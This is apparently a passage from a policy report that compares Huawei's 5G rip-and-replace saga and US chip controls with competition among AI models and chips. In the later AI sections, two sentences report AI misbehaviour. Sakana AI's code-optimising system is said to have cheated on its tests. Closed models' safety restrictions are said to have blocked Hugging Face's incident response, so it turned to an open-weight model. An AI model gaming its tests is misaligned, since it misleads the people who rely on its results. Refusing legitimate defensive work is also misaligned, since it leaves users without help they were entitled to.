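About 35 per cent of the operators that filed recent status updates reported trouble getting equipment, twice the proportion of six months earlier. The FCC granted 26 extensions in May and four more in June (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*). *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reported in September that the FCC had recently granted extensions. Another participant, Level 3, has until May 2027.

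Some carriers with unfinished replacement projects no longer use Huawei equipment. Nemont had removed all of its Chinese equipment by May, and so had Advantage Cellular, which was still waiting for the last three pieces of the replacement. Viaero promised to remove the last of its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026.

Proving that the old equipment is gone takes work too. A Utah provider that could not confirm it had properly destroyed its equipment paid $11,000 to settle the case, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC also proposed a $14,000 penalty for Stealth Communications, which it accused of refusing to let inspectors in.

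### The British and German deadlines

Britain gave its operators longer, telling them in July 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027 and to stop buying new Huawei 5G equipment at the end of 2020. The government expected its restrictions to delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion. The order covers only 5G, but early 5G depended on 4G equipment from the same vendor, so operators had to replace much of their Huawei 4G equipment as well. They also had to remove Huawei equipment from the network core by the end of 2023, a deadline BT missed for a small part of its network. At the start of December 2026, British operators had about a year left to meet the 2027 deadline.

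Germany asked for much less. In 2024 its three largest operators agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026, and to replace the Chinese software that manages their radio networks by the end of 2029. The 2026 deadline was easier to meet because the operators already relied mainly on other vendors in the core. They could keep their antennas and radios, although more than half of Germany's 5G radio equipment came from Huawei. The agreement avoids most of the tower visits that slowed the American programme, but it leaves Huawei hardware in German networks.

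The cost of replacing Huawei equipment therefore depended partly on what a government required operators to do. An estimate of switching costs based on the American programme reflects one of the most demanding sets of requirements, under which small operators with remote sites had to remove all their Huawei equipment and prove that they had destroyed it.

### Was choosing a vendor a one-time decision?

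In his 2020 speech, Barr called an operator's choice of 5G equipment "a one-time decision". He said operators needed a reliable system because "you don't have the luxury of tearing it out down the road", and that the system also had to let them move their 4G equipment smoothly to 5G.

Barr's own government was about to pay operators to replace Huawei equipment, and Britain soon ordered its operators to do the same. Those were political decisions, so AT&T is a better test. Nokia supplied about a third of its radio network, but in 2023 AT&T decided, without any government order, to move nearly everything to Ericsson. AT&T is rich, and the contract was large enough for it to bargain hard on price. A rural operator with a hundred towers would have found the same change much harder to afford. Barr was right that operators try to avoid switching suppliers, but he implied that switching was impossible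 when it was possible but expensive.

Barr also dismissed Open RAN as "pie in the sky". With Open RAN, the radio and the baseband unit connect through a published interface, so an operator can buy them from different vendors or run the baseband software on ordinary servers. Barr said the approach was untested and would not be ready for a decade, if ever.

Two months later Rakuten opened a nationwide mobile service in Japan that used open interfaces and software running on standard servers, and it later gained millions of subscribers. In the United States, Dish built a new Open RAN network that covered more than 70 per cent of the population by 2023. Its parent company, EchoStar, agreed in 2025 to sell much of its spectrum and began to shut the network down. EchoStar had heavy debts and was under pressure from the FCC over its use of the spectrum, so the closure is weak evidence about the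 technology.

Established operators have been more cautious than Rakuten and Dish, which were building new networks. Vodafone chose Samsung as the main supplier for an Open RAN project to replace Huawei at about 2,500 British sites. AT&T planned to carry 70 per cent of its wireless traffic on equipment with open interfaces by late 2026. That equipment would let AT&T mix vendors later, but so far Ericsson supplies most of it.

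Barr was wrong that it would take a decade before anyone could run a network on Open RAN, but his remark has held up well as a forecast about competition with Huawei. The five established vendors still take nearly all RAN revenue, leaving almost none for the new vendors that Open RAN was supposed to help.

### When switching pays

A customer should switch when the savings, discounted to today's value, exceed the costs of migration, retraining and disruption. Discounting matters because a dollar saved in ten years is worth less than a dollar now. If a switch saves S a year for T years and the customer's discount rate is r, the savings are worth:

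S × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. The discount rate is 8 per cent. The rural operator has 200 sites. The company pays $20,000 a month to use an AI model through an interface and could get the same work done elsewhere for 40 per cent less.

| | Operator with working equipment | Operator due to replace its equipment | Company using an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
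| Yearly saving | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $96,000 |
| Years counted | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Discounted saving | $10.1 million | $10.1 million | $89,000 |
| Migration | $30 million | $5 million | $25,000 |
| Retraining | $0.5 million | $0.5 million | $5,000 |
| Disruption | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $10,000 |
| Switch? | No | Yes | Yes |

The operator with working equipment would lose $21.9 million by switching, so a government that wants it to switch has to pay about that much or order it to take the loss. If the equipment is due for replacement anyway and the old vendor's new equipment would cost $25 million, only the extra $5 million counts as a cost of migration, and the operator gains by switching. A late entrant like Huawei could therefore win customers at the start of a new generation after failing to move them for years.

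The company recovers its $40,000 in five months. It might still stay if it expected its present supplier to match the lower price within four months, because switching would then save only $32,000. A company that spends $2,000 a month would save less than $10,000 in a year and might reasonably not switch, even though changing models is technically easy.

### How quickly customers change models

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin 2025) was the first careful study of this question, published in April of that year, two weeks before Smith testified. Fradkin collected daily figures for 249 models on OpenRouter, the routing service, from January to April and examined what happened when Anthropic and Google released new models. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within weeks.

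The new models did not simply take their rivals' customers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people stopped using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Fradkin saw no obvious fall in the use of DeepSeek or GPT-4o. Use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly, and no comparable model lost traffic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed more popular than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Gemini cost less than half as much per input token and scored 72.9 per cent on a coding test, against Claude's 60.4. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only weeks old, and Google limited its use at first. Fradkin thought Claude might also have qualities the tests missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools.

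He found that popular applications used several models at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most popular model in the coding assistants Cline and Roo Code, but both also made substantial use of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and others, so the applications were not tied to one supplier. This doesn't show how often each programmer changed models, because different programmers could have consistently used different ones.

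*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 358 model versions on the same service for 138 weeks, until October 2026. After a leading model's first month, its share of revenue halved within twelve weeks, and a year later it had about 4 per cent of its starting share. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, or about two-thirds under a stricter definition of a leading model.

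This differs from what Fradkin saw after the Claude release, probably because he looked at a few weeks around three launches, while Zhang and colleagues followed each model for up to a year. How fast a model lost share also depended on the task. Its share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but it did not decline in translation, where a newer model may offer little to someone who is already happy with the results.

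A model can lose share even if customers don't move existing work away from it. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical model's first year, and a leading model that was still on sale at the end of that year earned only about 8 per cent less than before. Much of the change came from new work going to new models. But Zhang and colleagues find that older models also lost share inside individual applications, so the arrival of new applications doesn't fully explain the decline.

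OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than most, and large companies with negotiated contracts seldom appear in its data. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) collects surveys of such companies. One found that only 11 per cent of American business teams had changed their model provider in the past year, while 66 per cent had moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. Another, of 100 executives at very large companies, found that 81 per cent of the companies were using or testing at least three model families in January 2026, up from 68 per cent the previous year.

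Investors in Anthropic and OpenAI ran these surveys, and Costa warns against relying on either one alone. But the two results are compatible, since companies rarely drop a supplier but often add one. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, began with OpenAI alone. In 2025 it tested other models on legal tasks and found seven that did better than its original system. Google's model was best at drafting, and one of OpenAI's was best at preparing for trial. Harvey now sends different tasks to different companies' models.

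Coinbase made Chinese models the default for its engineers, but it still uses frontier models to plan work and cheaper ones to carry it out, according to Rhodium Group. It can therefore move work back to frontier models whenever prices or quality change. A mobile operator, by contrast, can't keep a second vendor's radios on every tower as a backup.

Customers sometimes change models in an emergency. When Hugging Face discovered an attack on its systems in 2026, it first tried to use closed models through their makers' interfaces, but safety restrictions blocked its requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on its own machines to contain the attack. Hugging Face had engineers who knew how to do this, but most companies under attack would not have them.

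### Where leaving is expensive

Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the customer's own examples, makes it a little harder to replace. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on its old discharge letters can use the same letters to fine-tune a different one, but it has to pay for the training and check the results again. If it started with an open-weight model, it can keep the old version for as long as it likes. With a closed model, the supplier decides how long the version stays available, and Zhang and colleagues find that developers typically stop serving a version after sixteen months. The hospital then has to repeat the work even if it stays with the same supplier, so it is a good time to compare suppliers.

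Agents can tie a company more closely to a model. An agent is a program in which a model carries out a multi-step task, such as checking an invoice against a contract and then paying it. Shared conventions such as MCP make it easier to connect a new model to the company's data, but the company still has to rewrite the instructions it tailored to the old model and check that the new one doesn't pay the wrong people. A new supplier also means another security review and another data agreement, as Costa points out. If this work raised the migration cost in the table from $25,000 to $150,000, the company would stay with its supplier.

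Cloud services are harder still to leave. Customers promise to spend a set amount over several years in return for discounts, and they build their software around one provider's databases and security systems. Providers can also charge customers for moving their data out when they switch, although EU law bans such charges from January 2027. Britain's competition regulator found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider each year. The big cloud companies also sell models from several developers, so a customer can replace its model and keep everything else in place, which gives it one less reason to leave the cloud provider.

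Software written for Nvidia's chips is probably the closest thing in AI to a tower full of Huawei radios. McMahon explains that developers who give up CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, usually have to rewrite large parts of their code and use less mature libraries, where any exist. They also lose a large community of people who have already met the same problems. In early 2025 Nvidia's developer forums had new posts within days, while Huawei's were nearly inactive. Huawei sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them convert their programs.

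Most companies that use AI never write CUDA code, so this cost falls mainly on developers and cloud providers. It may also be shrinking. AI systems have become very good at writing software, and McMahon suggested in 2025 that they could help Huawei improve its own. Her example came from the Japanese company Sakana AI, which claimed its system could make programs for Nvidia's chips 10 to 100 times faster. Sakana later admitted that the system had found ways to cheat on its tests. AI has improved a great deal since then, but a company still needs enough chips to run the converted program, and Huawei has few to sell abroad.

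### Does dependence build up around the model?

Rhodium Group thinks it is hard to lock customers into an AI model, because models are becoming interchangeable and many companies already use several. It therefore expects the Chinese government to want more than downloads. The government would aim to lead people who like Chinese models to Chinese applications and devices, and eventually to data centres full of Chinese chips.

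In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI products have few of the network effects that would protect a first mover, which contradicts what Smith told the Senate. They rely largely on comments from people in the industry, including a memo in which a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage. They concede that suppliers might still find ways to keep their customers. The usage data is better evidence for their argument than the memo is, at least for developers who buy access to models through an API.

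Sharma worries more that a country's tools and engineers will, over time, come to depend on one family of models and its next release. Sharma compares this with Huawei, whose power came from "being the supplier everyone must return to".

The comparison works for spare parts and software updates, which a Huawei customer has to get from Huawei. It is less convincing for new models. A ministry that uses Qwen will want something better next year, but it could choose a model from DeepSeek, Google or Mistral. On OpenRouter, when an old model loses its place, a different company usually benefits. But developers there can switch much more easily than a ministry, which may have two engineers who know Qwen and no money to train them on anything else.

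Sharma and Rhodium Group therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think a customer can leave a model fairly easily today, and both think China wants to sell the layers around it. Sharma expects leaving to become harder as those layers accumulate, and says one sign would be that developers in Southeast Asia stop building their regional models on both American and Chinese ones. They were still using both in September 2026.

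### Was early AI adoption hard to reverse?

A forecaster who relied on the 5G episode in May 2025 would have expected most customers to still have the same AI supplier at the end of 2026. This was probably correct for businesses. If 11 per cent of teams left their provider each year, about 83 per cent would still be with the same one after nineteen months.

But the Huawei precedent is wrong about why customers stay. Rural operators kept Huawei because they could not afford to leave, whereas many companies kept OpenAI because they could add Anthropic or Google without leaving, and then move as much work as they liked. A supplier can therefore keep nearly all its customers and still lose most of their new business. The survey that found so few teams changing provider also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent in 2025,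 while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40. An investor in Anthropic produced those figures, so the true change may have been smaller.

Smith's version of the forecast, that early suppliers would be hard to replace, therefore proved a poor one for AI models, partly because the market was growing. In the stagnant RAN market, a vendor could grow only by taking business from another. Businesses' spending on generative AI more than tripled in 2025, according to the same investor, so a newcomer could overtake the leader by winning new business. Fradkin's paper, already available when Smith spoke, was a better guide than Huawei's history to how competition between AI models would develop.

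The forecast was more accurate for cloud services and for software that depends on CUDA, which are expensive to leave. American companies benefit from that lock-in. In May 2025, a forecaster who applied the lesson about lock-in should have worried less about Chinese models spreading through cheap downloads, and expected Huawei to have great trouble persuading anyone outside China to give up Nvidia.

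## US sanctions on Huawei and US chip controls on China's AI developers

Huawei has few AI chips to sell abroad, partly because rules that the US Commerce Department wrote in 2020 cut it off from the world's best chip factories. At the time, Huawei was known mainly for phones and base stations. Since October 2022, the US has applied similar rules to AI chips for all of China.

### How the rules reached foreign factories

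The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, accusing it of evading American sanctions on Iran. Suppliers then needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send Huawei American goods, software or technology, or foreign products in which controlled American parts made up more than about a quarter of the value. Balbontin (2025) counts 33 American companies among Huawei's 92 main suppliers in *Backfire*, a report for the think tank ITIF. Google could no longer provide its app store for new Huawei phones, although temporary licences let American companies keep updating older ones until August 2020.

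The listing left a large gap. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the company's phone processors, and TSMC manufactured them in Taiwan. TSMC could keep shipping the finished chips because they contained little American content.

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department widened its foreign direct product rule, which brings some foreign goods under American control because of the technology used to make them. TSMC used American machines, so it now needed a licence to make HiSilicon's designs for Huawei. Huawei could still have bought a finished processor from another designer, such as MediaTek, so in August Commerce extended the rule to any chip made with American technology if Huawei was the buyer or user.

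Every advanced chip factory relied on American machines, so the rule applied to all of them. A manufacturer that ignored it risked losing its supply of machines and parts. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020.

The US government allowed some exceptions. It licensed Qualcomm to sell Huawei 4G phone chips from November 2020, so Huawei had to sell 4G phones while its rivals sold 5G ones. The government revoked that licence in May 2024. In 2022 it permanently allowed American companies to work with Huawei on technical standards, because it did not want 5G and Wi-Fi to split into rival versions.

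### Phones, base stations and chips

The sanctions hurt Huawei's phone business most. Huawei had a fifth of the world smartphone market in 2019 and briefly outsold Samsung in spring 2020. Balbontin reports that its share then fell to almost nothing and had recovered to only 4 per cent by December 2024. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business, which is mostly phones, halved in 2021, according to TechNode (2022).

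Part of that fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of private and state-backed buyers in November 2020 for 100 billion yuan ($15.2 billion). Honor was then free to buy American chips again. Huawei and Honor together averaged 29 per cent of Chinese phone sales from 2022 to 2024, down from Huawei's 38 per cent in 2020.

Huawei recovered at home after August 2023, when it released the Mate 60, a phone with a new processor made in China. In 2025 it was again China's top phone seller, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*. It was still growing in the third quarter of 2026, while total smartphone shipments in China fell by 15.4 per cent (TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026)). Huawei's phones lack Google's apps, and few people outside China want a phone without them.

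Revenue from Huawei's network business fell by only 7 per cent in 2021, to 281.5 billion yuan, and more than half of that came from outside China, according to Fierce Network's *Huawei revenue drops, profits jump in 2021*. Converge Digest links a 31 per cent fall in Huawei's total sales in China that year to operators finishing their 5G networks. That can explain only a small part of the fall, because sales in China fell by roughly 180 billion yuan, while network revenue fell by about 21 billion worldwide. Most of the rest must have come from phones.

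HiSilicon had the most abrupt fall. In the second quarter of 2020 it was the world's third-largest supplier of smartphone processors, with 16 per cent of the market. Two years later its share was zero, because it had used up its stock and had no factory to make more. By early 2025 its share had recovered to 4 per cent.

### Huawei's finances since 2019

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Research spending (billion yuan) | Research as share of revenue |
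|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 131.7 | 15.3% |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 141.9 | 15.9% |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 142.7 | 22.4% |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 161.5 | 25.1% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 164.7 | 23.4% |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 179.7 | 20.8% |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 192.3 | 21.8% |
| January–June 2026 | 467.8 | 121.4 | 25.9% |

Huawei's profit rose by 76 per cent in 2021, even though its revenue fell sharply. Yicai Global's *Huawei Logs First Annual Revenue Drop* attributes the increase to greater efficiency and to asset sales, which do not recur. In that year's annual report, Huawei's rotating chairman wrote that "our fight to survive isn't over yet".

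Fortune (2025) described Huawei as thriving in February 2025. Revenue rose by 22 per cent in 2024 but by only 2.2 per cent in 2025, when it remained just below the 2020 record, according to Deccan Herald. Cloud revenue fell. China provided 70 per cent of revenue, compared with 59 per cent in 2019, although sales abroad were growing faster in 2025 (TelecomLead's *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Slows to 2.2%*).

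Huawei's revenue rose by a further 9.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, but its profit fell by 36 per cent to 23.8 billion yuan. BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) attributes the fall to research spending and the price of memory chips. Some of the research spending is a result of the sanctions, since Huawei has to develop things it used to buy. Memory became expensive for all phone makers because manufacturers had moved production to the kind that AI data centres use.

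### Did the sanctions backfire?

Balbontin argues that the sanctions made Huawei a stronger competitor and hurt American companies. Huawei is still the largest maker of telecom equipment. It says it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. Its HarmonyOS operating system, released three months after the Entity List decision, runs on more than a billion devices. Research staff made up 45 per cent of its workforce in the five years before the sanctions and 55 per cent in the five years after. American suppliers missed out on at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

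Balbontin argues that the United States acted too late. A congressional report warned about Huawei in 2012, and the company spent the following years building up its research and its sales in China. When the sanctions came, the Chinese state helped it again, including with about $30 billion for chip plants. Balbontin thinks the same sanctions might have crippled Huawei around 2010, and still supports keeping its equipment out of American networks, but recommends that Washington apply export controls together with allies or not at all.

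Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In both sets of figures the report gives, Huawei's share of the telecom equipment market rises by only two percentage points between 2018 and 2024. The chip rules also damaged this business less than Huawei's others, and Chinese state-owned operators reserved most of their orders for Chinese vendors. The new operating system and components mostly replaced things Huawei had been able to buy. Making them took skill and left Huawei less vulnerable to US sanctions, but the company would have had little reason to redesign 4,000 circuit boards if the old ones had still been available.

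The $33 billion is also a gross figure. Many people who would have bought a Huawei phone bought one from Xiaomi, Oppo or Honor instead. Those companies buy many of their processors from Qualcomm, whereas Huawei had mostly used its own, so Qualcomm may have gained more from Huawei's absence than it lost.

The best reply to Balbontin is to compare Huawei with what it would probably have become without the sanctions. Its revenue grew by about 24 per cent a year between 2014 and 2019, a rate it could not have sustained because the world smartphone market had stopped growing and several governments were excluding its network equipment. Even at 5 per cent annual growth after 2019, however, its revenue in 2025 would have been about 1,150 billion yuan, 31 per cent more than it was. The difference, about $39 billion in one year, is larger than Balbontin's estimate of what American suppliers lost over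 four years. This calculation overstates the damage a little, because Honor's sales now belong to another company.

Huawei would probably also have become a much stronger chip designer. In 2020 TSMC was making HiSilicon's processors with its newest method, 5 nanometres (smaller numbers mean newer methods that fit more circuitry into the same area). Huawei had introduced its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, with TSMC as the manufacturer. With continued access to TSMC, it could have entered the AI boom with chips from the same factories as Nvidia's, a global phone business to pay for them, and a reserved home market.

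Balbontin is right that Huawei survived and became more self-reliant, but most available evidence suggests it is smaller and technically further behind than it would have been without the sanctions. The sanctions may still prove a mistake if that self-reliance lets China ignore American pressure later, when more is at stake, but Huawei's accounts are not enough to determine whether it will.

### The controls on AI chips

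In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. The rules set performance limits instead of naming a company. The Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the number of bits in the values it works on, and the limit was 4,800.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit values, so it scored 4,992 (312 × 16) and needed a licence. But the first version of the rules applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia made versions that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

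| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips over both limits | Nvidia sells the A800 and H800 in China |
| October 2023 | Drops the data-exchange test | Nvidia replaces them with the much weaker H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory | Chinese chipmakers lose their foreign suppliers |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia stops selling it in China |
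| July 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume | Beijing discourages companies from buying it |
| December 2025 | President Trump agrees to H200 sales | Commerce considers applications case by case |

The H20 scores 2,368, less than half the limit, but it moves data in and out of memory faster than the H100, so it is poor for training models but quite good for running them. David Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" when sales resumed (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The plan to win business from Huawei depended on Chinese companies buying the H20. Within weeks, Nvidia halted production because the Chinese government objected, and reports in September said Beijing had banned large technology companies from acquiring the chip.

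The H200 is a much bigger concession. It scores about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score and over three times the 2022 limit. American rules had blocked sales of such powerful chips to China since October 2023, so by 2026 forecasters had no single American policy whose results they could measure.

Congress has been trying to reverse that loosening. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200, for at least eighteen months, but would still allow H200 sales case by case. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on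 3 December that Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures. His was the last approval needed to include them in the bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

The MATCH Act, another of the three, concerns chipmaking machines. China's chip factories use machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, whose engineers maintain them and supply spare parts. Rhodium Group explains that the act would use American jurisdiction over foreign products to make allies stop this work on restricted machines in China. The machines would then gradually lose precision and fail. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

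The MATCH Act's prospects were uncertain in early December. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, and the Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against it (IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026)). By 8 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill.

### How much compute China has

According to Rhodium Group, American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. The controls did not cause most of this gap, although their supporters find it the most encouraging figure. American companies were already far ahead in 2022, when the rules applied for less than three months. The ratio then doubled during a US investment boom that would have happened without the controls. Chan points out that Chinese developers were short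 of money as well as chips.

Chinese spending on computing has also been rising quickly. In the first half of 2026 it rose by 71 per cent at China Mobile, 97 per cent at China Telecom and more than 80 per cent at China Unicom, according to *从通信设备到AI算力，中兴通讯2026年前三季度实现营收1168亿元* (王, 2026), a report on ZTE's results. These three big state-owned operators planned to reduce their total investment from 353 billion yuan in 2023 to about 260 billion in 2026, because they had finished most of their 5G construction. Alibaba said in May that it would exceed its three-year investment plan. Computing equipment now brings in 38 per cent of ZTE's revenue.

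The controls have a clearer effect on what that money can buy. Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, have produced chips at 7 nanometres, but TSMC has more than eleven times as much capacity at newer methods alone. The main obstacle is lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light. ASML has never been able to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so Chinese factories have to print each fine layer in several passes on older machines. Each extra pass adds cost and another risk of misaligning the pattern, so fewer of the finished chips work.

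Rhodium Group estimates what this means for Ascend chips in 2027:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of China's 7-nanometre capacity used for Ascend | 25% | 50% |
| Share of chips that work | Most pessimistic assumption | 50% |
| Processors for Ascend chips | About 1.2 million | More than 6 million |

Doubling the capacity accounts for only 1.2 million of the difference, so the forecast depends mostly on how many of the chips work. Even the high estimate only matches the 6 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia shipped in the year to September 2025, and each Ascend chip is much less powerful. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips and delivers about 1.7 times the processing power of an Nvidia system with 72 chips, so each Huawei chip provides roughly a third as much. The Huawei system also uses 2.5 times as much energy for the same work.

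Chan reports a 2026 target of 750,000 for Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR chips. Cambricon, another Chinese company, planned to deliver 500,000 of its own chips.

Memory may limit China's production of AI chips even more than processors do. An AI chip has to read a model's weights continually, and ordinary memory is too slow, so manufacturers stack memory chips and mount them beside the processor. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85 per cent of this high-bandwidth memory, and America's Micron makes the rest. None of them can sell it to China. Huawei has relied on a stockpile and says it has designed its own. ChangXin Memory, the largest Chinese memory maker, hoped to begin mass production in 2026. Rhodium Group considers that plan unproven, so a factory could produce millions of working processors in 2027 and have too little memory to turn them into AI chips.

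Chinese developers have been open about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged in the technical report that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. The following month Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said that serving customers used up most of the team's compute, while American rivals could devote huge amounts to research.

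Developers have reasons to talk about a shortage, since it excuses a weaker model and may bring government help. But a Chinese company also has reasons to hide a weakness from customers and Washington, and DeepSeek admitted a specific flaw that others could check.

### Why the precedent supports opposite forecasts

Export controls reduce supply to Chinese customers, which gives Chinese suppliers a market. Suppose that without controls China's AI developers would buy 100 units of compute a year, 10 of them from Chinese chipmakers, and that with controls they can get only 50, 20 of them Chinese. Chinese chipmakers would double their sales and increase their share from 10 to 40 per cent, while developers would have half the compute they wanted. Observers could therefore disagree about whether the controls strengthened or weakened a rival, depending on whether they looked at the chipmakers or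 the developers.

The numbers are invented, but the real market has moved in the same direction. Before 2023, Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of China's AI chip sales. In 2025, Chinese chips made up 41 per cent, and about half of those came from Huawei.

| Evidence | Forecast it favours | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2025 revenue was below its 2020 record | Controls cripple | A stagnant phone market; bans on its network equipment |
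| The gap in data-centre spending doubled | Controls cripple | American companies' greater wealth |
| Chinese factories lack the best machines and memory | Controls cripple | China was behind in both before 2019 |
| Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the home market | Controls strengthen | Beijing discouraged purchases from Nvidia |
| China's top five chip-equipment makers grew by 36 per cent a year from 2024 | Controls strengthen | Subsidies and targets that date from 2014 |

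The shortage of chipmaking machines and memory is the best evidence that the controls work, because it results directly from restrictions on foreign sales. The growth of Chinese equipment makers is more important evidence against the controls than Huawei's market share. Chinese companies can win chip sales because Nvidia's chips are unavailable, but a Chinese equipment maker that learns to replace an American machine makes the controls less effective. Foreign companies still had about three-quarters of China's market for chipmaking equipment in 2026, though their sales there had been shrinking slightly.

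China wanted its own chip industry long before the sanctions, and in 2014 it set a goal of leading every major part of the business by 2030. But Chan thinks the American measures of 2019–2020 and 2022 greatly accelerated the effort, and expects controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term and speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Both effects could occur, so a forecast would be more useful if it estimated how many years separate them.

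Forecasters can also look at three other Chinese companies that lost American supplies. ZTE stopped most of its operations within a month of losing them in 2018, and survived because President Trump let it settle for a fine. That October, the US added Fujian Jinhua, a memory company about to start production, to the Entity List. American engineers left its factory, and it never became a significant producer. The US added Yangtze Memory to the list in 2022, when its factories were already running. It suffered badly at first, but had 13 per cent of the world market for flash storage chips by early 2026.

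Huawei and Yangtze Memory had working products, customers at home and time to prepare. Jinhua had none of these, and ZTE did not have enough time. These four cases suggest, but do not prove, that controls do the most lasting damage before a company has learned to make its product. In 2026 Chinese companies had learned to make 7-nanometre processors but were still learning to make high-bandwidth memory. Cutting off memory supplies may therefore do more damage than further limits on processors. The MATCH Act could also hurt companies whose factories are already running, because it would take away the maintenance that Yangtze Memory was able to keep.

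### Where each industry needs advanced chips

The chip rules did less harm to Huawei's network business than to its phone business, partly because base stations need few advanced chips. China's operators installed more than 4 million 5G base stations in about six years. Even at ten advanced chips each, a generous assumption, they would have needed around 40 million in total. Huawei sold about 240 million phones in 2019, which required 40 million processors every two months. A stockpile that would run out quickly in phones could therefore supply the network business for years. Older chips are also less of a problem in base stations, which can be somewhat larger or use more power, than in phones, where customers notice slowness and heat.

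AI depends on advanced chips even more than phones do. Developers buy them by the tens of thousands, and each Ascend 910C, a Huawei AI chip, uses about as much silicon as a dozen phone processors. Huawei makes both on the same scarce 7-nanometre production lines, so making more AI chips leaves it with fewer processors for the phones that helped restore its revenue.

AI developers have ways to cope that Huawei's phone business lacked. They can link more of the weaker chips together and accept a higher electricity bill, which China can afford better than most countries. They can also redesign a model to need less computing, buy smuggled Nvidia chips, or rent Nvidia chips in another country's data centre and bring the trained model home as a file. Huawei could not make up for an older phone processor by adding more of them to each phone, and it could not rent newer ones. These methods help explain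 why Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than the spending figures would suggest.

The chip controls also cover every Chinese company. When Huawei ran short of phone chips, customers could buy a Xiaomi phone with an American processor. No Chinese AI developer can freely buy Blackwell chips, so developers that need more compute at home have to turn to Huawei or Cambricon. This gives Chinese chipmakers more guaranteed demand than HiSilicon ever had, and makes them more likely to eventually catch up.

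In May 2025, Huawei's phone business was a better guide to the effects of chip controls than its position in 5G, which on its own would have led a forecaster to conclude that the controls hardly work. The phone business pointed to a severe shortage, then a recovery that began at home with inferior chips and reached few customers abroad. Chinese AI hardware had roughly followed this pattern by December 2026, although Beijing's resistance to the H20 makes it hard to know how much of the recovery at home was due to American policy. Huawei needed three years after losing access to TSMC to release a phone with a new processor of its own. If Chinese companies took as long to replace high-bandwidth memory, which they lost access to in December 2024, the shortage would last until about the end of 2027.

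## Competing for other countries' networks and AI systems

China's shortage of AI chips leaves Huawei with few to export, yet exports were Smith and Sacks's greatest fear in 2025. They expected other countries to buy whatever was available, as many seemed to have done with Huawei's base stations. But governments had made their decisions about Huawei for very different reasons, and some of those reasons apply to AI chips but hardly to AI models.

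### How Britain, Ethiopia and Malaysia decided

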